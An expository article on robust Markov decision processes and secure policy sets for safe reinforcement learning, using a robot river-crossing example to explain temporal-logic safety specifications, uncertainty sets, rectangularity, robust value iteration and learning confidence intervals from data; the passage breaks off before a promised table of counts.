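# Robust Markov decision processes and secure sets of policies for safe reinforcement learning

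## Markov decision processes and the problem of unknown dynamics

A robust Markov decision process (RMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting step by step in an environment that is partly random, where the exact probabilities are unknown but lie in known sets. A secure set of policies is a collection of ways of behaving in such an environment, each of which keeps the probability of a specified accident at or below a fixed limit for all the possible probabilities in those sets. Both are used in safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that studies how agents such as robots or power-grid controllers can learn from experience without doing serious harm as they learn. An agent restricted to a secure set can experiment freely with the policies in it. Both ideas extend the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which assumes the probabilities are known exactly.

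### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a set of states S with an initial state, a set of actions for each state, and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action.

A robot has to cross a river and then get past a hill. It starts in state s0, where it can pick "ford", which ends in a crash with probability 0.04, or "bridge", with crash probability 0.005. If it does not crash, it arrives in s1. There it can pick "cut", a direct line over loose ground with crash probability 0.05, or "detour", with crash probability 0.005. If it does not crash, it reaches the goal. These four probabilities are the engineers' best estimates. The engineers know only that the ford's crash probability lies in [0.02, 0.06], the cut's in [0.03,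 0.07], and those of the bridge and the detour in [0, 0.01]. An ordinary MDP cannot represent these intervals, so for now we treat the estimates as exact.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a general definition, in which a policy maps every finite history (the states and actions so far) to a probability distribution over the actions available in the last state. A randomised policy can spread the probability over several actions, while a deterministic one always puts it all on one. A memoryless policy depends only on the last state, while a history-dependent one may also depend on earlier states and actions. The crossing has four deterministic memoryless policies. The robot could also toss a coin to choose its action in s0, then in s1 take the detour if it came by the ford and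 the cut if it came by the bridge. This policy is randomised and history-dependent, and no memoryless policy reproduces it, because s1 is the same state whichever way the robot got there.

A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to each step, and the agent's aim is a high expected discounted return,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where π is the policy, t counts the steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Say that in the crossing the reward favours speed, so that the ford and the cut are the tempting choices.

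If P is known, finding the best policy is routine. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) reviews value iteration, which starts from V(s) = 0 in every state and repeatedly replaces V(s) with the maximum over actions a of R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum is over next states s′. For γ below 1, the values converge to the best achievable return from each state. Picking a maximising action in every state then gives an optimal policy, which is deterministic and memoryless.

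Reinforcement learning applies when the agent does not know P. The agent tries actions, observes the next state and the reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that have led to high reward. Q-learning does this by replacing the exact sum in value iteration with samples, while policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy directly. With either approach, the agent has to keep trying actions whose effects it does not yet know well. This is called exploration.

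### Safety as a bound on reaching a bad state

Mark some states as bad and fix a threshold p. A policy is safe if the probability that the agent ever enters a bad state is at most p. For a memoryless policy π, this probability is the smallest non-negative solution x of two equations:

- x(s) = 1 if s is bad;
- x(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) otherwise.

The solution must be the smallest one because the agent may loop forever among states that are not bad. Any constant then satisfies the second equation on those states, but the correct value is 0.

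We set p = 0.09 for the crossing. A robot that takes the ford and then the cut crashes at the ford with probability 0.04 and otherwise reaches the cut, where it crashes with probability 0.05. Its total crash probability is therefore 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.088. The same method gives the crash probabilities of the other deterministic policies.

| Choice in s0 | Choice in s1 | Crash probability on the point estimates |
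|---|---|---|
| ford | cut | 0.0880 |
| bridge | cut | 0.0548 |
| ford | detour | 0.0448 |
| bridge | detour | 0.0100 |

All four crash probabilities are below 0.09. So is that of every randomised policy, since it is an average of these four. By this calculation, the robot may use any policy, and if it is rewarded for speed it will take the ford and the cut.

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning instead uses a constrained MDP, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward and the expected discounted sum of costs has to stay below a limit. Goodall and colleagues object that this constraint does little to control long-run behaviour, because a policy can reduce the discounted cost of violations by delaying them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the expected cost. They also object that the constraint controls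 an expectation and not every trajectory. This is a weaker point, since any probability threshold above zero also lets some runs end in a crash. The real difficulty is discounting. A lemma by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shows that if the cost of each step is the probability of entering a bad state at that step, the expected undiscounted total is exactly the probability of a violation.

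### Temporal logic and the product model

Some safety requirements involve more than avoiding certain states. One of the test environments used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is a 15-by-15 grid with bombs and medics. An agent that steps on a bomb must be with a medic within ten steps and still be with one a step later. No cell is unsafe in itself, because whether the agent has broken the rule depends on how long ago it stepped on the bomb.

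Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such rules. Every state carries labels from a finite list, such as "crash" or "medic", so that a run of the MDP produces a sequence of label sets, called a trace. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace. Besides "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬), it uses four temporal operators:

- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
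- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step until then.

The requirement on the crossing is G ¬crash. The bomb rule is G(bomb → F≤10(medic ∧ X medic)), where F≤10 means "within 10 steps".

A formula is a safety formula if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix also violates the formula. G ¬crash is a safety formula because nothing that happens after a crash can undo it. F food, "the agent eventually finds food", is not, because an agent that has not yet found food may still find some later. The bomb rule also contains an F, but it is a safety formula because it sets a deadline of ten steps, after which a visit to a medic no longer helps.

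Every safety formula has a deterministic finite automaton that recognises exactly its bad prefixes. The automaton starts in a fixed state and moves at each step according to the labels of the environment's current state; some of its states mark a violation. Two states are enough for G ¬crash. The rule G(a → X b), "whenever a holds, b must hold at the next step", needs three: q0, where nothing is due; q1, where b is due; and q2, where the rule has been violated. Any label set containing a leads from q0 to q1. From q1, a label set without b leads to q2, one with b but without a leads back to q0, and one with both keeps the automaton in q1. The automaton never leaves q2. The bomb rule takes 22 states, most of which track the deadline.

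The product of the MDP and the automaton is a new MDP whose states are pairs (s, q). When the agent takes action a, the environment moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), as before, and the automaton updates its state according to the labels of s′. Goodall and colleagues give an example with the rule G(a → X b). From a state x with labels a and b, an action leads with probability 0.7 to a state y with label b, and with probability 0.3 to a state z with label a. The product starts in (x, q1) because a holds in x, so b must hold in the next state. It moves with probability 0.7 to (y, q0), where no obligation remains, and with probability 0.3 to (z, q2), which violates the rule.

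The construction yields the theorem that, under any policy, the probability that a run satisfies the formula equals one minus the probability that the product reaches a pair whose automaton state means "violated". The formula is then no longer needed, and the problem becomes one of reachability, as in the crossing, but in a larger MDP. For the bomb rule, the product has 225 × 22 = 4,950 states, compared with 225 for the grid alone.

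In the grid alone, a memoryless policy can be suboptimal because the right move in a cell depends on whether a deadline is running. The automaton state in the product records this, and some memoryless policy on the product always achieves the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

That result concerns safety alone. An agent that also wants as much reward as possible within the threshold may have to randomise. Suppose the probability of a crash on the crossing must not exceed 0.07. Ford then cut, at 0.088, would be too dangerous, and ford then detour, at 0.0448, would leave part of the permitted risk unused. A robot that picks between them at random at the start, choosing the first policy with probability 7/12 and the second with probability 5/12, crashes with probability exactly 0.07. For finite MDPs with one such threshold and an undiscounted total reward, Hamel-De le Court and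 colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, some mixture of at most two deterministic policies on the product is optimal.

The safe learning problem is then to maximise J(π) over all policies π whose probability of violating the formula φ is at most p.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

Every calculation so far has used exact values of P. This requirement is often prohibitive in practice, according to Suilen and colleagues, because the probabilities in reinforcement learning have to be estimated from samples, which introduces statistical error. Most methods with formal safety guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the relevant probabilities are known. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) assume that the part of the dynamics relevant to safety is known. They concede that this assumption is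 strong, but point out that most work on shields (components that block or replace an agent's unsafe actions) makes it too.

A small error in the estimates for the crossing could make a policy unsafe. Ford then cut is 0.002 below the threshold. If the ford's true crash probability is 0.043 instead of 0.04, the total becomes 0.043 + 0.957 × 0.05, or about 0.091, which exceeds the threshold. An error of the same size at the cut has nearly the same effect. Even with errors of this size, both probabilities lie well inside the intervals that the engineers started from. A reasonable amount of extra data would not establish whether the policy is safe. After 1,000 trips through the ford, the standard error of an estimate near 0.04 is about 0.006, three times the margin, and reducing it to 0.002 would take about 9,600 trips.

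Optimisation itself tends to produce this situation, in which the threshold lies just above the estimated risk. When taking more risk brings more reward, an agent that maximises return under a safety limit ends up close to the limit, where a small estimation error is enough for the true risk to exceed it. Selection adds to the problem, because among policies whose true risk is slightly too high, only those whose risk the data happen to understate pass the check.

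Experiments show the same failure. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built shields from maximum-likelihood estimates (the observed frequencies) in variants of three simulated environments. At small to moderate sample sizes, agents using these shields frequently missed the required level of safety, often while earning good rewards. This is the result one would expect when estimates are used as if they were exact, although each measurement rests on only 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three random seeds, which is coarse for a requirement such as 95 per cent.

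To work out how bad "ford then cut" could be, given everything they know, the engineers must find the worst case over the intervals, which they cannot do with a model that has discarded the intervals.

### Safety while the agent is still learning

A training process can do a great deal of damage before it produces a safe policy. Suppose the ford's true crash probability were 0.5 and the robot had no prior information about it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would keep sending the robot into the river until the crashes had lowered the ford's estimated value. The final policy would use the bridge and pass any test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives this tendency to misbehave during exploration as the reason for putting a shield between the learner and its environment.

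Safety during training requires every policy the agent follows to be safe, not just the final one. This includes half-trained policies and those the agent follows only to gather information. Checking the final policy can't ensure this, so engineers need some assurance about all the policies the agent might follow while learning.

Even that assurance is limited, because the threshold p applies to each run separately. Under the point estimates, a robot that chooses at random in both states of the crossing crashes with probability 0.049 per run. This is below p = 0.09, but the robot would still crash about 49 times on average over 1,000 training runs. Those crashes are harmless in a simulator, but anyone who trains on real hardware has to consider the number of runs when choosing p.

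Unknown dynamics make safety harder to ensure, because the agent needs good estimates to explore safely and has to explore to get good estimates. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that every interaction is therefore exploratory and may end in catastrophic failure. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study an intermediate case, in which the engineers know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The agent estimates the probabilities as it explores, and the shield is recomputed from time to time. This requires deciding when to recompute it and how much exploration to give up for safety in the meantime. The algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* approximates a stricter condition, that the policy must satisfy the safety constraints under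 the worst model still plausible given the data.

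## Robust Markov decision processes

An RMDP has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but it replaces the single transition function P with a set 𝒫 of transition functions. This lets it keep the intervals that point estimates discard. The uncertainty set U(s, a) contains the distributions that 𝒫 permits for action a in state s. In the crossing example, U(s0, ford) contains every distribution that gives the crash a probability between 0.02 and 0.06 and gives s1 the rest.

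A policy π now has a range of crash probabilities, one for each P in 𝒫. The largest of them is its worst-case probability,

w(π) = max over P in 𝒫 of Pr(π reaches a bad state under P),

and π meets the safety specification if w(π) ≤ p. An RMDP attaches no likelihoods to the members of 𝒫, so there is no average to take.

The definition describes a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary who knows that policy picks the member of 𝒫 that makes a crash most likely. The agent looks for the policy with the smallest w(π). If the true P belongs to 𝒫, a policy that keeps the crash probability below the threshold under the most harmful P also does so under the true P, so this reasoning does not require the river to be hostile.

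### Origins

Robust MDPs were studied before they had that name. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) traces the idea to Satia and Lave, who in 1973 restricted the transition probabilities to a polytope (a region with flat faces and finitely many corners) and proposed a way to evaluate policies, but did not prove that it converges. Suilen and colleagues add two later precursors from computer science, interval Markov chains and "bounded-parameter" MDPs.

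The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar's technical report *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) appeared in a journal and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) published *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both start from the observation that an optimal policy can be very sensitive to probabilities that are only estimates. Nilim and El Ghaoui had already proposed statistically motivated uncertainty sets in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), and claimed that these add robustness "at practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar isolated the independence assumption that makes such calculations valid, borrowing it from the economists Epstein and Schneider. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) derived the uncertainty set from a record of observations, so that it contains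 the true parameters with a chosen probability. They also analysed cases where the independence assumption is weaker or absent.

### Intervals, L1 balls and other convex sets

An interval set gives every transition its own lower and upper bound. The bounds still affect each other, because the probabilities of an action's outcomes must sum to 1. The lecture slides of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, have an example with two outcomes and the intervals [0.1, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.8]. The first probability must be at least 0.2 because the second is at most 0.8, and the second must be at least 0.6 because the first is at most 0.4. The usable intervals are therefore [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8].

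An L1 ball limits the total error of a distribution instead of the error of each probability. It contains every distribution P with

Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ d,

where P̂ is the estimate and the sum is over next states s′. Increases and decreases have to cancel, so the adversary can move at most d/2 of probability from some outcomes to others.

Both are special cases of convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members. The L2 ball and the Kullback-Leibler ball are also convex, but they have curved boundaries. The L2 ball limits the sum of the squared errors. The Kullback-Leibler ball limits the relative entropy between a distribution and the estimate, which measures how easily one can distinguish the two using data.

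The shape of the uncertainty set matters even when the sets permit the same error on any single probability. Suppose an action has four outcomes, each with estimated probability 0.25, after which the robot crashes with probability 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, respectively. The estimated crash risk is 0.425. With intervals of ±0.1, the adversary raises the probabilities of the two most dangerous outcomes to 0.35 and lowers the other two to 0.15, for a risk of 0.555. With an L1 ball of size d = 0.2, the adversary can move only 0.1 of probability from the safest outcome to the most dangerous one, and the risk is 0.525. An L2 ball of radius about 0.115, which also permits an error of 0.1 on any one probability, gives 0.512. Intervals are the most cautious here because they let every estimate be wrong by the full amount at once.

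They are also the easiest to compute with. For intervals and L1 balls, sorting the outcomes is enough to find the worst distribution. For Kullback-Leibler balls, Iyengar reduces the problem to a search over a single variable, while a general convex set needs a numerical optimiser. Statistical methods determine which bounds a given amount of data can justify.

A lower bound of zero on a transition probability can determine whether the agent ever reaches its goal. Suppose an action leads to the goal with a probability in [ε, 0.1] and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. If ε > 0, the agent eventually reaches the goal by repeating the action, but if ε = 0, the adversary can keep it in place forever. Many algorithms therefore require each transition to be possible under every P in 𝒫 or under none. The bridge and the detour don't meet this requirement, since their crash probabilities lie in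 [0, 0.01], but this causes no problem in the crossing because no run visits a state twice.

### Rectangularity

The uncertainty sets specify what the adversary can do at each state and action. A robust Markov decision process must also specify which of these choices the adversary can combine. Most of the literature falls into three cases, illustrated here on the crossing.

- **(s,a)-rectangular.** 𝒫 is the product of the sets U(s, a), so any choice for one state and action can go with any choice for another. The crossing with its four separate intervals is of this kind.
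- **s-rectangular.** Choices in different states are independent, but choices for different actions in one state may depend on each other. Suppose the water level governs both ways over the river, and the ford is always six times as dangerous as the bridge. If the ford's crash probability is f, with f in [0.02, 0.06], the bridge's is f/6.
- **Non-rectangular.** Choices in different states depend on each other. Suppose rain swells the river but binds the loose ground on the hill, so that the cut's crash probability is 0.09 − f. As f runs from 0.02 to 0.06, the cut runs from 0.07 down to 0.03.

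With s-rectangular sets, the reward the agent can guarantee may depend on whether the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions and one unknown number x in [0.1, 0.9]. The first action earns 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise; the second earns 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise. An adversary who sees the action sets x = 0.9 against the first and x = 0.1 against the second, so the agent expects 55 either way. An adversary who must fix x beforehand can do no better than x = 0.5, which gives the agent an expected reward of 75. The agent must choose its action by tossing a fair coin to guarantee this. If it always takes the same action, an adversary who knows the policy can limit its expected reward to 55. The usual convention for s-rectangular sets is that the adversary knows the policy but not the outcome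 of the coin toss, so the best policy may have to randomise.

In *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) prefer s-rectangular sets because (s,a)-rectangular ones often produce overly cautious policies. They also extend their method to the k-rectangular and r-rectangular forms of limited dependence.

### Why independence makes the problem tractable

Rectangularity lets engineers compute the worst case backwards. In the crossing with separate intervals, the worst crash probability of the cut is 0.07, whatever the adversary chose at the ford. Engineers can therefore compute this probability once, store it as the value of s1 and use it for every route that leads to s1.

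Iyengar's proof makes the same step in general. It splits the adversary's strategy into a distribution p for the current step and a plan q for all later steps. If every p can go with every q, then

max over (p, q) of E_p[risk under q] = max over p of E_p[max over q of the risk under q].

The inner maximum is the worst-case value of the next state, so the calculation needs only one number per state. The proof also shows that the agent can do as well with a deterministic policy that ignores the past as with any other policy. The split fails in the rain example because s1 has no single value. The worst risk at the cut is 0.07 if the adversary chose f = 0.02 at the ford and 0.03 if it chose f = 0.06.

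Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem classified the cases for discounted rewards and an adversary who fixes P once and for all. The table follows the summary by Suilen and colleagues. "Cost" means how hard it is to compute the worst-case value of a given policy.

| Type of set | Best policies, convex set | Cost, convex set | Best policies, nonconvex set | Cost, nonconvex set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | deterministic, memoryless | polynomial | deterministic, memoryless | NP-hard |
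| s-rectangular | randomised, memoryless | polynomial | randomised, history-dependent | NP-hard |
| non-rectangular | randomised, history-dependent | NP-hard | randomised, history-dependent | NP-hard |

No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem. Without rectangularity, the agent may also need memory, because what happens in one state is evidence about the probabilities in another.

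A short construction shows why the problem is hard. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C" and turns it into a process in which the agent has no choices. The process picks a clause at random and goes through its three terms in order. At the term "A" it moves to a bad state with probability x_A, and at "not B" with probability 1 − x_B. Otherwise it continues to the next term, and it ends safely after the last one. For each letter, the adversary picks one number between 0 and 1 that applies wherever the letter occurs. The bad state is certain only if every clause contains a term with probability 1, in which case the numbers give a way to make the whole formula true. Deciding whether the worst-case probability is 1 is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true, a standard NP-hard problem. The set of numbers the adversary can choose from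 is convex, so convexity alone does not make the problem easy.

Under (s,a)-rectangularity the same question is trivial, because the adversary can satisfy every clause by treating A as true in one and false in another. The calculation is fast because it no longer requires a variable to have the same value in every clause, and that requirement made the problem hard.

### How much caution rectangularity adds

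Dropping the links can only enlarge the set of models, so a policy that is safe on the rectangular set is also safe on the true one. The only error this can introduce is that the engineers may reject policies that are safe on the true set.

In the rain example, this error makes a safe route look unsafe. The fastest route, ford then cut, crashes with probability f + (1 − f)(0.09 − f). On [0.02, 0.06] this is largest at f = 0.02, where it equals 0.0886, so the route is below the threshold of 0.09. With independent intervals, the adversary combines the worst ford probability, 0.06, with the worst cut probability, 0.07, and the result is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.07 = 0.1258. If rain instead made both places more dangerous, so that the cut's probability was f + 0.01, the true worst case would also be 0.1258, and rectangularity would add no extra caution. It adds caution only when the worst choices at each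 step cannot occur together.

Iyengar gives a more extreme example, adapted from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is 1/3 whatever the proportion. Let b be the unknown probability of blue. The ball is not green with probability 1/3 + b, and a ball that is not green is red with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b). These two probabilities multiply to 1/3 because b is the same in both. A rectangular model lets the adversary use a different b at each stage. If b can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red in this model ranges from 1/9 to 1.

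Iyengar nevertheless considers rectangularity often appropriate over a finite number of steps, because errors in different periods typically have independent sources. Independence is plausible if engineers surveyed a river and a hillside separately, but less so if both estimates depend on the same faulty sensor or weather forecast. Repeated visits to the same state raise another difficulty, because a rectangular adversary may change its choice between visits.

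Robust policies also earn less reward when the estimates are right. In three randomly generated stopping problems, Iyengar compared ordinary policies with robust ones built from sets at the 95 per cent confidence level. The robust policies earned about 15 per cent less under the estimated probabilities, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. He calls these experiments preliminary, and three random instances are weak evidence about safety problems, where the gap between the two cases may be quite different.

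### The robust Bellman operator

For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the lowest worst-case probability of reaching a bad state comes from repeated use of one operator, T, which turns a list of values x into a new list:

- (Tx)(s) = 1 if s is bad;
- (Tx)(s) = minₐ max Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) otherwise, where the maximum is over the distributions in U(s, a).

The minimum is over the agent's actions and the maximum is over the adversary's replies. Robust value iteration starts with x = 1 in the bad states and 0 elsewhere, then applies T repeatedly. After n rounds, x(s) is the lowest worst-case probability of a bad event within n steps. The values rise towards the smallest solution of x = Tx, and choosing a minimising action in each state then gives an optimal robust policy. A fixed memoryless policy π can be evaluated by replacing the minimum with the average over actions, weighted by π(a | s).

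Iyengar proves that the corresponding operator for rewards is a contraction when the discount factor γ is below 1, so each application multiplies the distance between any two lists of values by at most γ. This gives a known bound on the error after any number of rounds. The PRISM slides also call the operator for reachability a contraction, but this can fail without discounting because a harmless loop keeps whatever value it starts with.

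The maximum over U(s, a) is the inner problem. For intervals, a greedy method solves it exactly. Suilen and colleagues state it for an adversary who minimises reward; for one who maximises the chance of a crash, the order of the successors reverses:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current value x, most dangerous first.
2. Give each next state its lower bound. The budget is 1 minus the sum of these bounds.
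3. Go down the list and raise each probability to its upper bound for as long as the budget allows.
4. Give what is left of the budget to the first state that cannot reach its upper bound, and leave all later states at their lower bounds.

An action in the PRISM slides has three outcomes with probability intervals [0.39, 0.41], [0.09, 0.11] and [0.49, 0.51]. Suppose the probabilities of crashing after these outcomes are 1, 0.46 and 0. The lower bounds sum to 0.97, which leaves 0.03 to assign. In the worst case, as much of this as possible goes to the most dangerous outcome, so the first rises by 0.02 to 0.41, the second rises by 0.01 to 0.10, and the third stays at 0.49. The worst-case crash probability is 0.41 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.46 = 0.456. No other permitted distribution is worse, because any further shift would move probability from a more dangerous outcome to a less dangerous one.

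For an L1 ball of radius d, the adversary adds up to d/2 to the probability of the most dangerous outcome and takes the same amount from the others, starting with the safest.

The extra computation over ordinary value iteration is modest, though not always negligible. On random problems with 500 states and 10 actions per state, Iyengar's program needed about 150 rounds with or without robustness, but took roughly 9 seconds with it and 5 without. With 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds instead of 136. These timings come from unoptimised code more than twenty years old, run on curved sets rather than intervals. Robust policy iteration alternates between finding the worst case for a policy and improving the policy, and may solve the inner problem fewer times. Suilen and colleagues report that it seems to be the preferred method, but know of no extensive experiment that confirms the advantage.

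### The crossing in the worst case

Every action in the crossing has two outcomes, a crash and a safe continuation. The crash has value 1, so in robust value iteration the greedy method always assigns it the highest probability in its interval.

| Round | cut | detour | x(s1) | ford | bridge | x(s0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0694 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
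| 3 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0694 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |

In round 1, the calculation for s0 uses a value of 0 for s1, so it includes only the danger of crossing the river. In round 2, the value of s1 is 0.01, and the value of the ford is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01 = 0.0694. The values don't change in round 3. The safest policy takes the bridge and the detour, and its worst-case crash probability is 0.0199.

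The version of the operator for a fixed policy gives the worst case of each route:

| Choice in s0 | Choice in s1 | On the point estimates | Worst case | At most 0.09 in the worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | detour | 0.0100 | 0.0199 | yes |
| ford | detour | 0.0448 | 0.0694 | yes |
| bridge | cut | 0.0548 | 0.0793 | yes |
| ford | cut | 0.0880 | 0.1258 | no |

Ford then cut stays within the threshold under the point estimates but exceeds it by more than a third in the worst case. Either action is acceptable without the other. Setting all four probabilities to their upper bounds gives the worst case for every policy here. In larger models the most harmful P usually depends on the policy, because how dangerous a next state is depends on what the agent will do there.

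### Stochastic games and verified values

The game between agent and adversary corresponds exactly to a turn-based stochastic game, an older model in which two players with opposite aims take turns to steer a partly random process. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) converts an RMDP with (s,a)-rectangular sets into such a game by adding an adversary state for every state s and action a. When the agent takes a in s, the game moves to this new state with certainty. The adversary then picks a distribution from U(s, a), and the agent's next state is sampled from it. The added states have a neutral reward, so the value of the game equals the value of the RMDP.

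The adversary usually has infinitely many distributions to choose from. If U(s, a) is a polytope, the adversary needs only the corners, since it can reproduce any other point by randomising over them. But even interval uncertainty sets can have exponentially many corners, and a program that lists them all soon runs out of memory. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid this by solving the inner problem directly, without building the game.

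The main benefit of the reduction is a reliable rule for when to stop. Value iteration approaches the true risk from below but gives no bound on the remaining error. Suppose a robot waits in a state where, at each step, it crashes with probability 0.00000005, reaches the goal with the same probability and otherwise stays. It will eventually crash with probability 0.5. The first iteration raises the value from 0 to 0.00000005. A program that stops once the change falls below one millionth would stop there and return a risk of practically zero, and underestimating risk is the more dangerous error in a safety calculation.

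According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, PRISM and another tool, IntervalMDP.jl, use stopping rules that do not guarantee an accurate result. Methods developed for stochastic games address this by computing a second sequence of values that approaches the true value from above, and stopping when the two sequences are close enough. Loops need special treatment because they can keep the upper values from falling. Meggendorfer and colleagues adapt these methods to RMDPs, which provides a bound on the error at any time. In their own benchmarks, their prototype solved models with a million states in under a minute and was several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools.

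For most set shapes, the guarantee depends on the Constant-Support Assumption, that the possible next states are known and only their probabilities are uncertain. This assumption holds for L2 and Kullback-Leibler balls and many intervals, but not for the bridge's interval of [0, 0.01]. For polytopes that break the assumption, the fast method with a guarantee covers maximisation of total reward but not minimisation, which includes crash probabilities. In those minimisation problems, users must choose between a fast algorithm without a reliable stopping rule and a slower one that builds the game.

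### Choosing among equally robust policies

Several policies can have the same worst-case value and still differ greatly under every other P. Suppose a raft also crosses the river, and the engineers know that its crash probability is exactly 0.01, while the bridge's crash probability lies in [0, 0.01]. If the agent takes the detour after crossing, the worst-case crash probability is 0.0199 with either the raft or the bridge, so robust value iteration can select either. But the bridge is never more dangerous than the raft, and it is safer unless its true crash probability is exactly 0.01.

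Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) add a rule for such ties in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every P in 𝒫 and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. An optimal robust best-effort (ORBE) policy has the best possible worst case and is also best-effort. They add this rule because the environment is rarely an opponent. For example, the wind around a drone does not respond to the drone's policy.

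Their main example has two states and concerns reward. In the first state, action a1 leads to the rewarding second state with probability ξ and action a2 with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies in [0, 0.5]. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and the agent never leaves the first state, so every policy earns nothing and is optimal in the robust sense. But for every ξ above 0, always taking a2 earns more than any other policy, so it is the only best-effort policy.

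Abate and colleagues prove that an ORBE policy exists for every s-rectangular RMDP. To find one, their algorithm first computes all policies with the best worst case. If there are several, it keeps those that do best under the most favourable P. If only one policy remains, it must be best-effort, because any policy that dominated it would match it in both the worst and the most favourable case and so would also remain. If several remain, the algorithm compares how fast the value of each policy improves as P moves from the worst case towards the most favourable one, and then makes the reverse comparison, starting from the most favourable case.

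The experiments test the method on grids where an agent may slip and stay in place. In each direction the agent can choose between an action with a fixed slipping probability and one whose slipping probability lies in an interval with the same upper end, so the second action is never worse and the two tie in the worst case. PRISM's robust value iteration chose the second action in 21 to 90 per cent of the states, depending largely on which action came first in the model file. A second run for the most favourable probabilities raised the share to 100 per cent. This roughly doubled the running time on small grids and added about a tenth on grids with 10,000 states. The grids contain these ties by design, so the results confirm that the method works but do not show that ties are common in practice.

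The rule breaks only exact ties. If the raft's crash probability were 0.0099 instead of 0.01, its worst case would be slightly better than the bridge's, and the agent would have to take the raft even if the bridge was almost certainly safer. Abate and colleagues leave for future work policies whose worst case is close to the best.

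## Building uncertainty sets from data

So far the engineers have known the intervals for the crossing in advance. Usually they have to derive them from recorded transitions, and a finite record can't determine an interval with certainty. It can support a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which here means that the true transition function lies in the learned RMDP with a stated confidence.

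### From counts to intervals

Suppose the robot has taken the ford n times and crashed k times. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the crash probabilities that are compatible with this count. At its upper end, k or fewer crashes in n trips would have a probability of only τ/2, where τ is a small error allowance. At its lower end, k or more crashes would be equally unlikely. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who build shields on RMDPs learned in this way, give the two ends as

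lower = B(τ/2; k, n − k + 1),  upper = B(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k),

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b puts probability q. For k = 0 the lower end is 0, and for k = n the upper end is 1. Whatever the true crash probability is, an interval computed from n independent trips contains it with probability at least 1 − τ.

An RMDP needs an interval for every uncertain transition, and each of them may miss. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, even if the errors are correlated. Engineers who accept an overall error of δ can therefore give each of ψ transitions the allowance τ = δ/ψ, and obtain

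Pr(P ∈ 𝒫) ≥ 1 − ψτ = 1 − δ.

In the standard method, which Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) describe in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, ψ is the number of combinations of a state, an action and a next state. An untried action gets the interval [0, 1] for each next state. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) divides the allowance among only the unknown transitions, so each gets a larger share. Dividing the allowance among more intervals widens each one slowly, because the width grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/τ. With 10,000 intervals instead of four, each is less than twice as wide when samples are plentiful.

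The crossing has eight uncertain transitions, two per action. For each action, the interval for not crashing is one minus the interval for crashing, so either both contain their true probabilities or neither does. It is therefore enough to divide δ = 0.05 among the four actions, which gives τ = 0.0125 for each. The table uses invented counts for the ford and keeps the detour's interval at [0, 0.01].

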